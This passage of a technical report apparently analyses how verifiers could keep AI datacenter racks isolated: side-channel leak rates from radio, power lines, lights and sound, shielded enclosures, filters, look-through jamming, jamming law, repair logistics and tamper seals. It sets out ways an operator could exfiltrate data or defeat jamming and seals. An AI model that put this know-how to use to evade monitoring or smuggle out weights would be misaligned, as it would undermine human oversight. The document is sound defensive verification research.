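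If the parties are in a hurry, Cankaya thinks they should begin with the channels that are fast even without hidden hardware. He expects these to be radio emission from standard components and signals in power lines, though he doesn't score each channel separately.

The evidence in the survey supports this well for radio but less well for power lines. Cankaya says that a power line can carry at least several megabits per second, but that is the rate for modems, which are added hardware. With software alone the rate was 1 kbit/s, a hundred times slower than radio through a concrete wall. Power lines are still worth dealing with early, because a power cable leads straight out of the rack and has to stay connected, whereas a radio signal spreads out and weakens in the air.

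Cankaya repeated the ranking in his system overview, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team dates to 23 June 2026, less than a month after the survey. There he states outright that airborne radio and power lines are the fastest side channels to look out for, whereas in the survey he only expected this of ordinary hardware, with no hidden hardware present. He refers readers to the survey for the details, so the overview doesn't count as independent confirmation.

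### Did Cankaya change his mind?

In his April research note, Cankaya called the risk from physical leaks "negligible", assuming the use of broadband radio jamming and acoustic noise generators. He thought only heat and magnetism would remain after jamming, and these work over less than a metre. He called physical containment necessary, but left it to others as a separate engineering problem.

By the end of May he had taken on that problem himself, and it had grown. The fastest leak in the survey, BitJabber, is 300 times faster than the 1 kbit/s in the note, partly because its receiver stood right next to the computer. He hadn't named power lines among the channels left over after jamming, but they were now near the top of the list. The proposed defences had expanded to enclosures, filters, sensors and teardowns. By June he was calling it an open question whether good enough power filters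 could be mass-produced.

In all three documents, Cankaya thinks that taps can work and that the physical leaks are manageable at modest cost. His estimates of the work required and the leakage that would remain did change, and his optimism in the survey depends on tolerating a few kilobits per second. Some of the change comes from the survey addressing a harder question, since it also allows for hardware hidden by a government, while the note mostly discusses leaks from unmodified computers. But BitJabber used only standard memory and was already six years old by then, so the April assessment was too relaxed even for unmodified computers. At 100 kbit/s, a 10-kilobyte answer takes less than a second to send, whereas Cankaya had assumed it would take minutes.

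### From a desktop PC to an AI rack

In some ways a datacenter is a bad place to signal from. Fans and pumps drown out faint sounds, and thousands of neighbouring chips emit radio noise. Cankaya points out that most demonstrated attacks rely on parts that AI servers don't have, such as keyboards, monitors, speakers and hard-drive lights. He also notes that nobody had demonstrated the thermal and magnetic channels in a datacenter.

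The argument that racks lack the necessary parts is weaker for light than for sound. An AI rack has no keyboard, but it has many network ports with status lights, and Guri lists experiments that used the lights on routers and network cards. Cameras picked up such signals from tens or even hundreds of metres away. A verification regime would fill the hall with cameras pointed at the racks, and any camera whose pictures reach the prover could serve as the receiver. Guri also describes a channel through the infrared lamps of security cameras, which carries about 20 bit/s per camera. Inspectors should therefore check the cameras as well.

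Other differences favour the prover. The table already includes the advantage of a cooperating sender and receiver, because the experiments with deliberate leaks assume them. But the researchers mostly used standard PCs and cheap sensors, whereas the prover can choose its power supplies and place a good receiver at the best spot in the next room.

Many machines could also send the same message together. If all 72 accelerators in a rack did so, a receiver would pick up roughly 72 times as much signal power as from one. For weak signals, the Shannon–Hartley limit rises in proportion to signal power, so a leak of 100 bit/s could in principle grow to about 7 kbit/s. This estimate is optimistic from the prover's point of view because it assumes that the machines stay in step, that they all have an equally clear path to the receiver, and that the noise is no worse than in the laboratory. Machines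 doing different work would partly jam each other.

The difference in power draw is even larger. A rack uses about 135 kW, so a 1 percent change is 1.35 kW, more than a desktop PC normally uses. Whether a receiver can read such a change depends on where it is. In the PC experiments, transmission was 100 times slower when the sensor was moved from the computer's own supply line to the building's electrical panel, where the power use of other equipment gets mixed in. At a site with 1,389 racks, 1 percent of one rack's power is only about seven millionths of the total. The signal would be much easier to read just outside a rack boundary than at the edge of the site, unless the whole site varied its power together. That would produce a very large signal, though probably a slow one.

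The measurements in this literature cover only part of the comparison:

- Researchers have measured deliberate signalling between a cooperating sender and receiver, but on PCs.
- They have measured how distance, walls and a computer's case weaken radio signals, and how a shared electrical panel slows down a power-line signal.
- The effects of many accelerators acting together and of a rack's high power draw are extrapolations here. MIRI's survey cites no measurement from an AI rack for either.
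- The noise of a full machine hall is also missing from the survey's evidence, and it could easily outweigh the prover's advantages.

It is hard to say which effects are larger, but for radio the metal cabinets and the noise probably matter more than the prover's advantages, which would make the 300 kbit/s figure too high for a receiver outside a closed rack. On the power lines, the prover's advantages seem stronger, and the 1 kbit/s figure may well be too low. A fairly cheap experiment could settle much of this, using one real rack, software written to leak as fast as possible, and receivers at the proposed boundary. The prover can run that experiment in private at any time, so the verifier should want its own results before agreeing to a threshold.

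### Reading a GPU from across a room

All the rates in the table come from deliberate signalling, in which software on the computer chooses the message and the receiver knows what to listen for. Passive eavesdropping is harder, because the computer's owner isn't helping and the listener can use only what the machine happens to reveal. It also has a longer public history. According to MIRI's survey, Wim van Eck showed in 1985 how to reconstruct the picture on a screen from its stray radio waves, and in 2013 researchers recovered encryption keys from the sounds a computer made while running.

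Eavesdropping on AI models used to require getting very close. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) reports using a GPU's magnetic field to recover the full structure of several well-known image-recognition networks. The field dropped sharply whenever the GPU finished one step of the network and paused before the next, so an eavesdropper could tell the steps apart. But magnetic signals fade quickly with distance, and according to Xiao and colleagues, such methods need a sensor within millimetres of the GPU's power cable.

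Xiao and colleagues extended the range to several metres by using radio instead. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and a radio receiver that fit in a backpack, and a neural network trained to work out from the recorded signal the design of the model running on the GPU. They tested it on five consumer GPUs and 260 model designs that were not in its training data. The recordings lasted 0.12 seconds on average. ModelSpy identified the type of layer running at each moment with 97.6 percent accuracy and estimated the layers' settings, such as their size, with 94.0 percent.

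The 97.6 percent accuracy comes from the main test, with the antenna one metre from the computer. The paper's summary also mentions a working distance of up to six metres, but the 97.6 percent figure was not measured at that distance. In a separate test on one GPU model, layer accuracy was above 86.7 percent at five metres but fell to 42.3 percent at seven. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent even behind a wall of wood, glass or concrete. A preliminary trial with a larger dish antenna worked from more than ten metres.

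A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the computer lowered layer accuracy from 97.1 to 88.4 percent, but at two metres it had almost no effect. ModelSpy also did worse on unfamiliar hardware, averaging 70.5 percent accuracy when Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another. This would hinder a prover less than a thief, because the prover already owns thousands of the right GPUs to train on, while a thief might struggle to obtain one.

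The distance matters most for the isolation assumption, because the activity of an unmodified GPU was readable from the next room without its owner's help. A prover who controls the software should be able to do better. The result is given as an accuracy score, so the data rate has to be estimated. If a description of one of the smaller test models takes around 100 bits, recovering it from a 0.12-second recording corresponds to very roughly 800 bit/s at one metre. That is in line with the slower radio figures in the table and gives no reason to expect dramatically faster leakage.

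ModelSpy also recovers only the structure of a model, not its weights or its answers to users' questions, and a prover has no use for the structure of its own model. Each test computer ran its model on a single consumer GPU, whereas an AI rack may split one model across dozens of accelerators whose signals overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest separating those signals with several antennas, but leave that for future work.

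*Kraken* (2026) targets the weights themselves, again using radio emissions picked up at a distance. Its scenario is limited to a victim who has adapted a public model using LoRA, so the attacker already knows most of the weights and needs only the small set that changed. To steal a company's own secret model, an attacker would have to recover every weight.

ModelSpy also gives the prover a more specific reason to distrust the verifier's sensors. A radio sensor beside the racks is much like the equipment used in that paper, but it is closer and runs all year. If its recordings left the building, they could reveal how the prover's models are built. Cankaya's alarm-only rule would keep those recordings inside.

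## Which controls reduce physical leakage, and by how much?

The Shannon–Hartley formula, *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), gives the maximum rate at which ordinary hardware can leak data, just as it does for hidden radios. A control can lower this capacity *C*, in bits per second, by reducing the signal power *S* that reaches the receiver, raising the noise power *N* or narrowing the usable frequency band *B*, in hertz.

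Engineers measure power ratios in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a factor of ten, so 30 dB is a factor of a thousand and 60 dB is a factor of a million. In a 100 MHz band, a signal 30 dB below the noise can in principle carry about 144 kbit/s, enough to send a 1 TB model, compressed 16-fold, in 40 days. At 60 dB below the noise, the limit is about 144 bit/s, and sending the same file would take 110 years.

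Each further 10 dB of attenuation cuts the capacity tenfold once the signal is well below the noise, but by much less while the signal is above it. A hidden transmitter whose signal arrives 40 dB above the noise has a capacity of 1.3 Gbit/s in the same band, and weakening it by 10 dB still leaves 1.0 Gbit/s. A shield's decibel rating therefore doesn't guarantee a particular data rate. A 60 dB enclosure limits a signal that was level with the noise to 144 bit/s, but it leaves the stronger transmitter with 1.4 Mbit/s. Inspectors therefore still have to search for hidden hardware inside a shielded building.

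### Shielded rooms and racks

Based on the calculation in MIRI's survey, 1 mm of mild steel should weaken radio waves at 800 MHz, the frequency of the BitJabber leak, by more than 1,200 dB, which is far more than any instrument could measure. Real enclosures reach only 60 to 100 dB because they have openings. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures* (1988), a handbook from the US Navy's construction command, ranks doors as the weakest point, followed by seams, then metal cables and pipes, then air ducts and drains.

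Several companies sell shielded racks. ETS-Lindgren (2026) publishes figures for its Model 5261, and ETS-Lindgren's *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)* describes a stronger model. Spectrum Control's *EMSEC Cabinets* covers a range of cabinets for equipment that handles secrets.

| Enclosure | Attenuation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| ETS-Lindgren 5261 | 50 dB | 10 kHz, electric field only |
| ETS-Lindgren 5261 | 80 dB | 30 MHz to 1 GHz, and at 5 GHz |
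| ETS-Lindgren 5261 | 60 dB | 10 GHz |
| ETS-Lindgren 5260 | Up to 100 dB | 10 GHz |
| Spectrum Control, standard | At least 60 dB | 100 kHz to 1 GHz |
| Spectrum Control, on request | At least 100 dB | Up to 18 GHz |
| Some enclosures designed to the US specification NSA 94-106, according to MIRI | 100 dB | 100 MHz to 10 GHz |

ETS-Lindgren tests the 5261 to IEEE 299, a public standard. An inspector could repeat the basic test, which compares the power a receiver picks up from a transmitter with and without the shield between them, and expresses the ratio in decibels. MIRI suggests that inspectors switch on a jammer inside the enclosure and look for leaks outside. They should do this with the racks, cables and hoses installed, because the manufacturer's figure is a poor guide to how well a cabinet shields after someone has drilled holes in it. Spectrum Control likewise says that its cabinets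 need testing and certification "as a complete configuration" before they can hold secret equipment.

These products suit ordinary electronics better than AI racks. The 5260 holds 3,000 pounds (1,360 kg), but its optional fan tray is inadequate for cooling 135 kW. MIRI therefore proposes a single enclosure around a pod of eight racks. It would need about 68 m² of sheet steel, 1 mm thick, costing $310 to $445. Fabrication would cost more than the steel, but MIRI still doesn't expect the enclosure to be the main expense.

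Shielding a pod of this size is normal practice. NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011) is a guide specification for rooms of up to 50 m². Shielding an existing hall is harder, because the building's columns and beams pass through the shield. According to the 1988 handbook, the metal skin expands and contracts against those fixed points, which can crack its welds.

### Magnetic fields and distance

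Sheet metal still lets low-frequency magnetic fields through. MIRI cites purpose-built coils that sent 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium at 2 kHz. Thicker metal helps, but distance is a much cheaper defence.

Near a source, the field falls with the cube of the distance. This region extends to the wavelength divided by 2π, which is 24 km at 2 kHz and so includes the whole datacenter. At that frequency, moving a receiver from 1.5 metres away to 15 metres weakens the field a thousandfold and the received power a millionfold, or 60 dB. At 1 GHz, the region ends within 5 cm, and beyond it a tenfold increase in distance reduces the received power by only 20 dB. Distance is therefore most effective against low-frequency leaks, which shielding reduces least.

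The parties can enforce this with a strip around each pod where the prover may keep no equipment of its own, including phones, laptops and spare servers. The strip also guards against leaks through heat and vibration, which have been readable only at very short range. The parties also need to keep metal cables away from the racks, because a wire that passes close to a rack can pick up its emissions and carry them through a wall. NATO's rules for secure facilities, as summarised in etm4u's *NATO TEMPEST 19" Rack Systems According to SDIP-27, SDIP-28 and SDIP-29 Standards*, set minimum separations between classified and unclassified cabling for this reason.

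Some sensors have to stay near the racks. A gateway like the one for the cooling data could round each temperature to the nearest degree within a 20-degree range and forward it once a minute. Each sensor's readings would then carry at most 0.07 bit/s, and one sensor on each of 1,389 racks would bring the total to about 100 bit/s.

### Vents, pipes and doors

Eight AI racks give off about 108 kW to the air, roughly a tenth of their heat. If the air warms by 15 °C, the pod needs around 6 m³ of air per second. At 3 metres per second, that requires 2 m² of openings for the intake and another 2 m² for the exhaust.

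Shielded rooms use a metal honeycomb for this. A radio wave can't travel freely through a metal tube that is narrow compared with its wavelength. NAVFAC gives the frequency below which a round tube blocks waves as

*f*_c = 6,929/*D* MHz,

and its attenuation below that frequency as

31.9 (*L*/*D*) √(1 − (*f*/*f*_c)²) dB,

where *D* is the diameter and *L* the length, both in inches. A typical honeycomb has cells a quarter of an inch wide and an inch deep. At 10 GHz, the formula gives about 119 dB, which is excellent.

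But *f*_c for those cells is 27.7 GHz, so a hidden transmitter's signal at 60 or 140 GHz would pass through the vents. The table has no attenuation figures above 18 GHz. To block 140 GHz, the holes would have to be narrower than 1.3 mm, which makes it harder to push enough air through. MIRI's design adds conduits with at least two right-angle bends, which removes the direct line of sight that links at these frequencies need. Metal walls still reflect some of the signal around the bends, so somebody should measure how much gets out.

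Another option is to cool the air inside the enclosure with water and have no vents. ETS-Lindgren (2026) offers liquid cooling for a shielded enclosure called Red Edge. The pipes must then block signals, as vents must, because an empty pipe two inches wide lets through signals above about 3.5 GHz. NAVFAC recommends inserts with many small holes, and warns that these reduce the pressure. It also calls for a metal collar where the pipe meets the shield. Under US government rules, it calls for six inches of insulating pipe just outside the shield as well, so that stray currents can't run along the metal. MIRI would connect both the pipes and the coolant electrically to the enclosure wall.

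Doors can leak even when they are shut. NAVFAC cites a US Army study in which two common types of door lost as much as 15 dB of shielding within four months of routine use. A 15 dB loss would let a leak that had been held to 144 bit/s grow to about 4.6 kbit/s. Doors that seal with an inflatable tube shield best, but they take seven seconds or more to open, which matters in a fire.

An open door provides almost no shielding. During a ten-minute repair, a hidden 1 Gbit/s transmitter could send 75 GB, enough for a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold. Unmodified memory leaking at 100 kbit/s would send only 7.5 MB in the same time. The safest rule is to switch off the whole pod before anyone opens it, but then one failed tray stops eight racks. A small lobby with a shielded door at each end would let technicians in while one door stays shut. They still shouldn't bring in their own electronics, because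 they could carry in the prover's receiver.

### Power cables

A power filter uses coils and capacitors to pass the slow alternating current of the mains and block faster signals. NAVFAC describes US government requirements of more than 100 dB of attenuation from 14 kHz upwards. Filters often do worse once installed. In the Navy's early tests on working installations, they provided 20 to 30 dB less attenuation than required between 14 kHz and several megahertz. A heavy load can saturate the coils and let through frequencies the filter should block. Some filters also hardly work in a narrow band of frequencies, which a test at a few fixed frequencies can miss.

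Even a perfect filter must pass mains current and any signal close to it in frequency. MIRI notes that filters built for secret facilities typically leave a gap in the kilohertz range. If the gap is 10 kHz wide, one cable can carry up to 10 kbit/s when the signal is as strong as the noise, and up to 67 kbit/s when it is 20 dB stronger. An eight-rack pod with 64 power cables could then leak between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s.

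MIRI proposes adding electrical noise to each cable, which it expects to reduce the capacity to tens of bits per second. That seems plausible for signals in the kilohertz range, but a prover can also signal by slowly varying the racks' power draw. If the signal is 40 dB above the noise, a band only 100 Hz wide allows 1.3 kbit/s. Masking a 1 percent change in one rack's load would take a device that can draw or supply several kilowatts, much more than a small signal generator clipped to the cable can handle.

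A battery could smooth out these slow changes by drawing constant power from outside. Hiding a 1 percent change that lasts an hour takes just 1.35 kWh of storage per rack. But the prover could make much larger changes, and fully hiding those would require a battery system on the scale of the site's emergency power.

If a transformer serves only the monitored racks, no office or workshop shares their circuit, so a receiver can't be placed there. Someone further up the supply could still measure the racks' combined power draw. The verifier would need to control the transformer room, which is much easier than controlling every socket in the building.

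The cost of the filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order, and MIRI couldn't determine how much mass production would lower the price. This uncertainty accounts for much of the range in MIRI's estimate of $35,000 to $150,000 per pod.

### Data cables and lights

Every metal wire that crosses the shield needs a filter, because it can act as an antenna on the far side. Glass fibre doesn't conduct electricity, so it needs no filter and can pass through a narrow metal tube. A tube five times as long as it is wide attenuates signals well below its cutoff frequency by about 160 dB. The remaining copper management cables should therefore be replaced with fibre wherever they leave the enclosure.

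Fibre can itself leak information, because it picks up vibration. Commercial instruments can use an ordinary fibre as a microphone by sending in light and measuring how vibration changes the light that comes back. One such product detects vibrations of up to 50 kHz. MIRI expects that optimised hardware could get megabits per second this way, although nobody has demonstrated that on a rack.

MIRI proposes that no light from the prover's equipment should leave the enclosure. At the boundary, a device belonging to the verifier converts the incoming light into an electrical signal and sends the same data on with a new laser. This removes hidden wavelengths and cuts off the microphone. A pod that only serves finished models needs a handful of optical modules at a few hundred dollars each. A pod used for training large models would need hundreds, costing a single-digit percentage of the servers'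 price.

Status lights are easy to deal with. A steel enclosure hides them from the hall, and opaque covers hide them from any cameras inside. Technicians use these lights to find faults, so someone has to check that the covers go back on after each repair.

### Sound and vibration

The same steel also blocks airborne sound well. MIRI estimates that a single panel weakens ultrasound by about 88 dB, because sound hardly passes between air and metal. Each right-angle bend in a duct weakens sound by 15 to 25 dB, so a vent with two bends provides 30 to 50 dB, far less than the wall around it. Speakers playing random noise near the vents could mask some of the sound that escapes, including ultrasound.

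To limit sound travelling through solid objects, the racks must not touch each other and must stand on pads that absorb vibration. The coolant is harder to isolate, because water in a pipe carries sound very well. MIRI suggests letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure, which would also expose any cable hidden in the pipe. This would work acoustically, but it is hard to combine with the closed, pressurised circuits that cool AI racks. An open tank lets in air, which encourages corrosion, and it needs another pump, so an operator might reasonably refuse to risk eight racks on it.

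### Look-through jamming

Jamming drowns out signals with noise, but the noise also keeps the verifier's own receivers from detecting them. MIRI's survey describes two versions of look-through, a military technique that lets the verifier jam and listen at the same time.

In the interrupted version, the jammer stops very briefly at an unpredictable time while the sensor checks for signals. A hidden transmitter could be designed to stop sending whenever the jamming stops, but it can't react until the end of the jamming reaches it. If the transmitter is 2 metres from a jammer and sensor placed together, that takes about 6.7 nanoseconds, and the last signal it sent before reacting takes just as long to reach the sensor. The sensor therefore has about 13 nanoseconds to detect the transmission. Sound travels much more slowly, so the same distance gives about 12 milliseconds, which is why MIRI considers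 the method particularly effective for ultrasound.

In the continuous version, the jammer never stops. The sensor receives a copy of the noise, or the secret number that generates it, and subtracts the noise from the signal it picks up. MIRI cites an experiment with ordinary radios that used this method to reduce the noise by 39 dB.

One pod would need directional antennas pointed at the racks, a noise source for every band the parties care about, and a receiver behind each jammer with a small metal plate in between. An electrical version of this setup would cover the power cables, and speakers and microphones would cover sound carried through the air. MIRI argues that the noise can be far stronger than anything the racks normally emit without harming them. The prover will want to test that claim before accepting it, because any later fault in a jammed rack could start a dispute about who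 caused it.

MIRI expects to push hidden signals far below the noise by using the enclosure to weaken the signal and the jammer to raise the noise. Both effects apply fully when one rack transmits to another, because the receiving rack has its own jammer pointed at it. If the receiver is outside the enclosure, the effects don't fully combine, because the steel weakens the jammer's noise as much as it weakens the signal.

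Suppose an unshielded hidden signal would arrive outside 40 dB above the natural noise, the enclosure attenuates signals by 60 dB, and the jammer is 40 dB stronger than the signal. The signal then ends up only 40 dB below the noise outside, which allows about 14 kbit/s over 100 MHz. Adding the two protections would wrongly put it 100 dB below the jamming noise.

A prover could try to defeat the jamming itself in several ways:

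- A receiver with several antennas can partly cancel noise that comes from one direction. Jammers in different places make this harder, and inspectors can look for such antennas.
- The noise protects only the bands it covers. A jammer that stops at 10 GHz does nothing against a 60 GHz link.
- Anyone who learns the secret number behind the noise can subtract it as well as the verifier can. The number has to come from hardware that the prover can't read, in a building that the prover owns.

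The listening half has weaknesses too. Radio noise keeps echoing inside a metal box after the jammer stops, quite possibly for longer than 13 nanoseconds, so the interrupted version may not work well for radio in the enclosure that MIRI wants to put around it. The continuous version doesn't remove all of the jammer's noise. If the jammer is 60 dB stronger than the hidden signal and the sensor removes 39 dB, the remaining noise is still 21 dB stronger than the signal. The sensor would have to detect a 0.8 percent rise in total power, which a warming amplifier could also cause. A prototype would settle most of these questions. Until someone builds one, it seems safer to rely on the jammer only for blocking and to treat any detection as an extra benefit.

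MIRI's target of a few kilobits per second of leakage for each rack or pod is loose for a large site. A site with 100,000 accelerators has about 174 pods of eight racks. At 5 kbit/s each, they could together leak 870 kbit/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in about three and a half months. Keeping the whole site below 10 kbit/s would limit each pod to 57 bit/s, which requires nearly 20 dB more protection than MIRI's target. A second, weaker shield around the building might provide that for radio, but the power cables would have to be improved separately.

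### Is jamming legal?

A private operator in the United States can't simply install these jammers. Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere wilfully or maliciously with licensed or authorised radio communications, including the federal government's. Section 302 bans making, importing, selling or using radio devices that break Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules. The FCC makes no exception for jammers used inside a private business. In 2014, the hotel company Marriott paid $600,000 to settle an FCC case about blocking guests' own Wi-Fi hotspots on its premises.

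Section 302 does exempt devices for the federal government's use, so the easiest route in the United States is probably for a federal agency to own and run the jammers. An agreement of this importance would need new legislation anyway, and Congress could include an exemption. Britain's Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 also makes deliberate interference an offence. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union requires members to avoid harmful interference with each other's radio services.

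MIRI treats the law as out of scope, but suggests that the enclosure may help because it keeps the noise inside. That argument is reasonable under section 333 but weaker under section 302, which covers the device itself.

Without shielding, even a 1-watt jammer can disable nearby GPS receivers. If it spreads its power evenly over 10 GHz, the main civilian GPS signal's band, about 2 MHz wide, gets 0.2 milliwatts. With nothing in the way, this would arrive at a GPS receiver 100 metres away about 28 dB above the receiver's own noise, enough to stop it working. Behind a 60 dB enclosure, it would be 32 dB below the noise and harmless. The jammer therefore has to switch off when somebody opens the door. Opening the door then removes both the shielding and the jamming, which is another reason to power down the racks first.

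### Secure facilities and Security Level 5

Governments have dealt with equipment that leaks information for decades. The US codename TEMPEST covers both the leaks and the defences against them. Ordinary datacenters have adopted few of these defences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current datacenter standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions outside classified settings.

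The most ambitious attempt to bring such rules to AI is Security Level 5, or SL5. The research organisation RAND introduced the term in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It means security that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable attackers. A non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, is turning this into detailed requirements. In a first draft, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, call for:

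- a network with no outside connections, and a physical limit on the data rate out of the areas that hold model weights
- rooms built to ICD 705, the US rules for facilities that handle intelligence secrets, with continuous walls, soundproofing and normally no windows
- radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning, with no wireless devices
- racks in enclosures that meet NSA 94-106 wherever they process the most sensitive models
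- two authorised people present at all times

A verifier would also want much of this hardware. But Thiergart and colleagues believe that such capabilities can't be added at short notice, while MIRI expects its defences to go into existing datacenters quickly. Their different goals explain most of the disagreement. SL5 has to protect encryption keys, and a 256-bit key leaks in about a quarter of a second at 1 kbit/s. A verifier that mainly wants to stop bulk transfers can tolerate a slow leak, so it can accept cheaper enclosures. The SL5 draft is also unfinished, and its *Open Questions* include how strict the TEMPEST rules should be and how to isolate shared power and cooling.

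The established rules also differ from MIRI's design in whom they suspect.

| Practice | Main suspects | Who approves the site |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPEST rules | Outside eavesdroppers | The government that owns the secrets |
| ICD 705 facilities | Outsiders and individual staff | A government official |
| SL5 draft | Foreign states and individual staff | The operator's own security chief or site manager |
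| MIRI's design | The operator | The verifier's inspectors |

The first three assume that the organisation running the site is trustworthy, even if some of its employees are not. A two-person rule, for example, works against a single disloyal technician, but if the prover's government has ordered the cheating, both people may be taking part. At least one of them would have to work for the verifier. The prover would then have reason to worry about that person. RAND's report identifies special access for compliance purposes as a particular concern because it bypasses many other defences.

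Rival governments would also struggle to use TEMPEST limits as a common standard because some of the important documents are secret. According to the training company SANS, the US requirements are in a classified document, and certification is extremely expensive for private companies. NSTISS's *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), the US guidance on separating secret from ordinary equipment, became public only after a freedom-of-information appeal. The United States is unlikely to show Chinese inspectors the exact levels at which it considers its own equipment safe, or to accept China's word about Chinese equipment. The parties would have to agree on new limits that both can publish, and test equipment against them with open methods such as IEEE 299.

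## How is isolation maintained after the first inspection?

An inspection can show that a rack was isolated on the day of the visit. People then repair the rack and update its software over years of use, and eventually remove it. Something may also have gone wrong before the first inspection. The table shows when, over a rack's life, the claims behind the isolation assumption could become false.

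| Stage | What could go wrong | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Someone builds a radio into a tray or alters a chip | No hidden transmitter |
| Delivery | Someone opens a crate and swaps a part | No hidden transmitter |
| Installation | A contractor lays an unlisted fibre or drills through the shielding | Every cable accounted for, or weak leakage |
| Operation | New software makes the racks leak faster, or a shielded door wears out | Weak leakage |
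| Repair | A technician fits a new part, moves a cable or leaves with a drive | Cables, transmitters or hand-carried data |
| Removal | Old drives and circuit boards leave with results still on them | No hand-carried data |

The remaining claim, that isolation lasts, fails if a change goes unnoticed at any stage. X-raying each tray on arrival partly compensates for what inspectors can't see at the factory or in transit. Repairs are harder to control because they continue for as long as the racks are in use.

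### How often somebody opens a rack

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that the run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, 78 percent of them caused by hardware. That is one interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). A site with 200,000 GPUs runs 4.8 million GPU-hours a day, so at one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours it would have 96 failures a day.

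Results from other clusters are similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that rate would mean 58 interruptions a day at the larger site. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. That would mean 123 failures a day at the larger site, although 17 events are too few for a precise rate.

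Many failures don't require a technician at the rack. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting the job on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. The paper also cites a study of 256 GPUs where the figure was 73 percent. At those rates, between 26 and 74 of the 96 daily failures would need a reset, a repair or a replacement, and staff can do some resets remotely. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM. If those percentages refer to servers, the site would have 16 to 41 broken ones a day. Planning for fifty physical repairs a day therefore seems reasonable, though that may be somewhat high.

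If the site keeps its racks in shielded enclosures of eight, it has about 350 enclosures, and technicians would open each one about once a week. If they switched off all eight racks for two hours each time, the operator would lose a little over 1 percent of its computing time. The operator could instead leave broken trays in place and repair them once a month. On average, about 1.5 percent of the trays would then be waiting for repair, but technicians would open only about 12 enclosures a day. This arrangement seems worthwhile for both sides, provided the other trays can work around the broken ones.

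Escorting the technicians is practical. If one of the verifier's inspectors watches each repair for two hours, 50 repairs a day require 12 or 13 eight-hour shifts. Covering those shifts takes about 20 inspectors, allowing for weekends and holidays. Over a year, a single large AI site would need about 4,600 shifts. That is about a third of the 14,302 days that the IAEA, the UN-linked agency that checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, spent in the field worldwide in 2023.

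### Spare parts and old drives

If every repair replaced a different tray, 50 repairs a day would replace more than a third of the site's 50,000 trays within a year. An inspection of every tray before installation would therefore soon be out of date unless spares were inspected the same way. Three X-ray machines could keep up with the spares if each tray took an hour.

Inspectors can check replacement parts in advance if the operator keeps its spares in a locked store on site. When a tray fails, the inspector picks the replacement at random and occasionally takes another spare away to dismantle. The prover can't predict which spares the inspector will dismantle, so it would risk exposing an implant every time it put one in the store. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) recommends a similar "choose or keep" protocol for seals.

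Parts that leave the datacenter are a bigger worry than parts that arrive. The drives in a single Lenovo compute tray could hold 15 copies of a 1 TB model. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of IBM's failures required repair by the vendor, so broken equipment routinely leaves datacenters. The safest rule is that storage drives never leave. Technicians remove them from the broken tray, and an inspector watches a machine shred them. Other chips on the circuit boards also keep data without power. Even a 64 MB firmware chip could hold 32 million tokens at 16 bits each, so the parties may have to destroy the boards as well and give up warranty repairs.

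The accelerators' main memory loses its contents when the power is off, so it doesn't need to be shredded. Technicians' laptops are harder to deal with, because diagnosing a fault often requires connecting one to the rack, and a laptop can carry out as much data as a drive. The operator could keep a few laptops permanently inside the boundary, where inspectors can count them. Technicians could then use a terminal behind the tap to type the few lines they need to report to the manufacturer.

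### Seals

A seal records whether somebody has opened something but, unlike a lock, isn't meant to stop them. Defeating a seal means opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a copy, so that nobody notices. Cutting it off doesn't defeat it, because the inspector will see the damage, as Johnston (2005) points out in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*.

*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) describes tests in which Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory quickly defeated every seal it studied, using simple methods that almost anyone could use. The laboratory reports that this took between three seconds and two hours per seal, with an average of four minutes. Each extra dollar spent on a seal added less than a second to the time needed to defeat it. By 2005 the team had defeated at least 20 types of seal that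 were in use for nuclear applications.

These results are about 20 years old. Johnston writes that sponsors rarely wanted to pay for rigorous testing of the attacks, and the results don't show how often an alert inspector would have noticed them. He also says that simple, cheap changes almost always make a seal much better at revealing tampering, and that a lot depends on the procedure around it, from buying and storing the seals to training the people who examine them. But a prover with a national laboratory and a supply of identical seals to practise on is a stronger opponent than the team was.

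The procedure is particularly weak when the host won't let inspectors touch its equipment. Johnston and colleagues warn that inspectors then have to watch the facility's own staff attach the seal, and the staff could fail to close it properly. Datacenter operators may well insist on this rule for racks worth $4 million each.

Johnston and colleagues prefer what they call anti-evidence seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve a sign of tampering until the next inspection, which gives the intruder time to erase it. An anti-evidence seal holds a secret and destroys it when opened. Their prototype, the Time Trap, has parts that cost less than $8 and stores a different secret code for every minute. When somebody opens the container, it displays the time and the code for that minute, and erases all the later codes. An inspector who later opens the container and sees the wrong time or code knows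 that somebody had already opened it.

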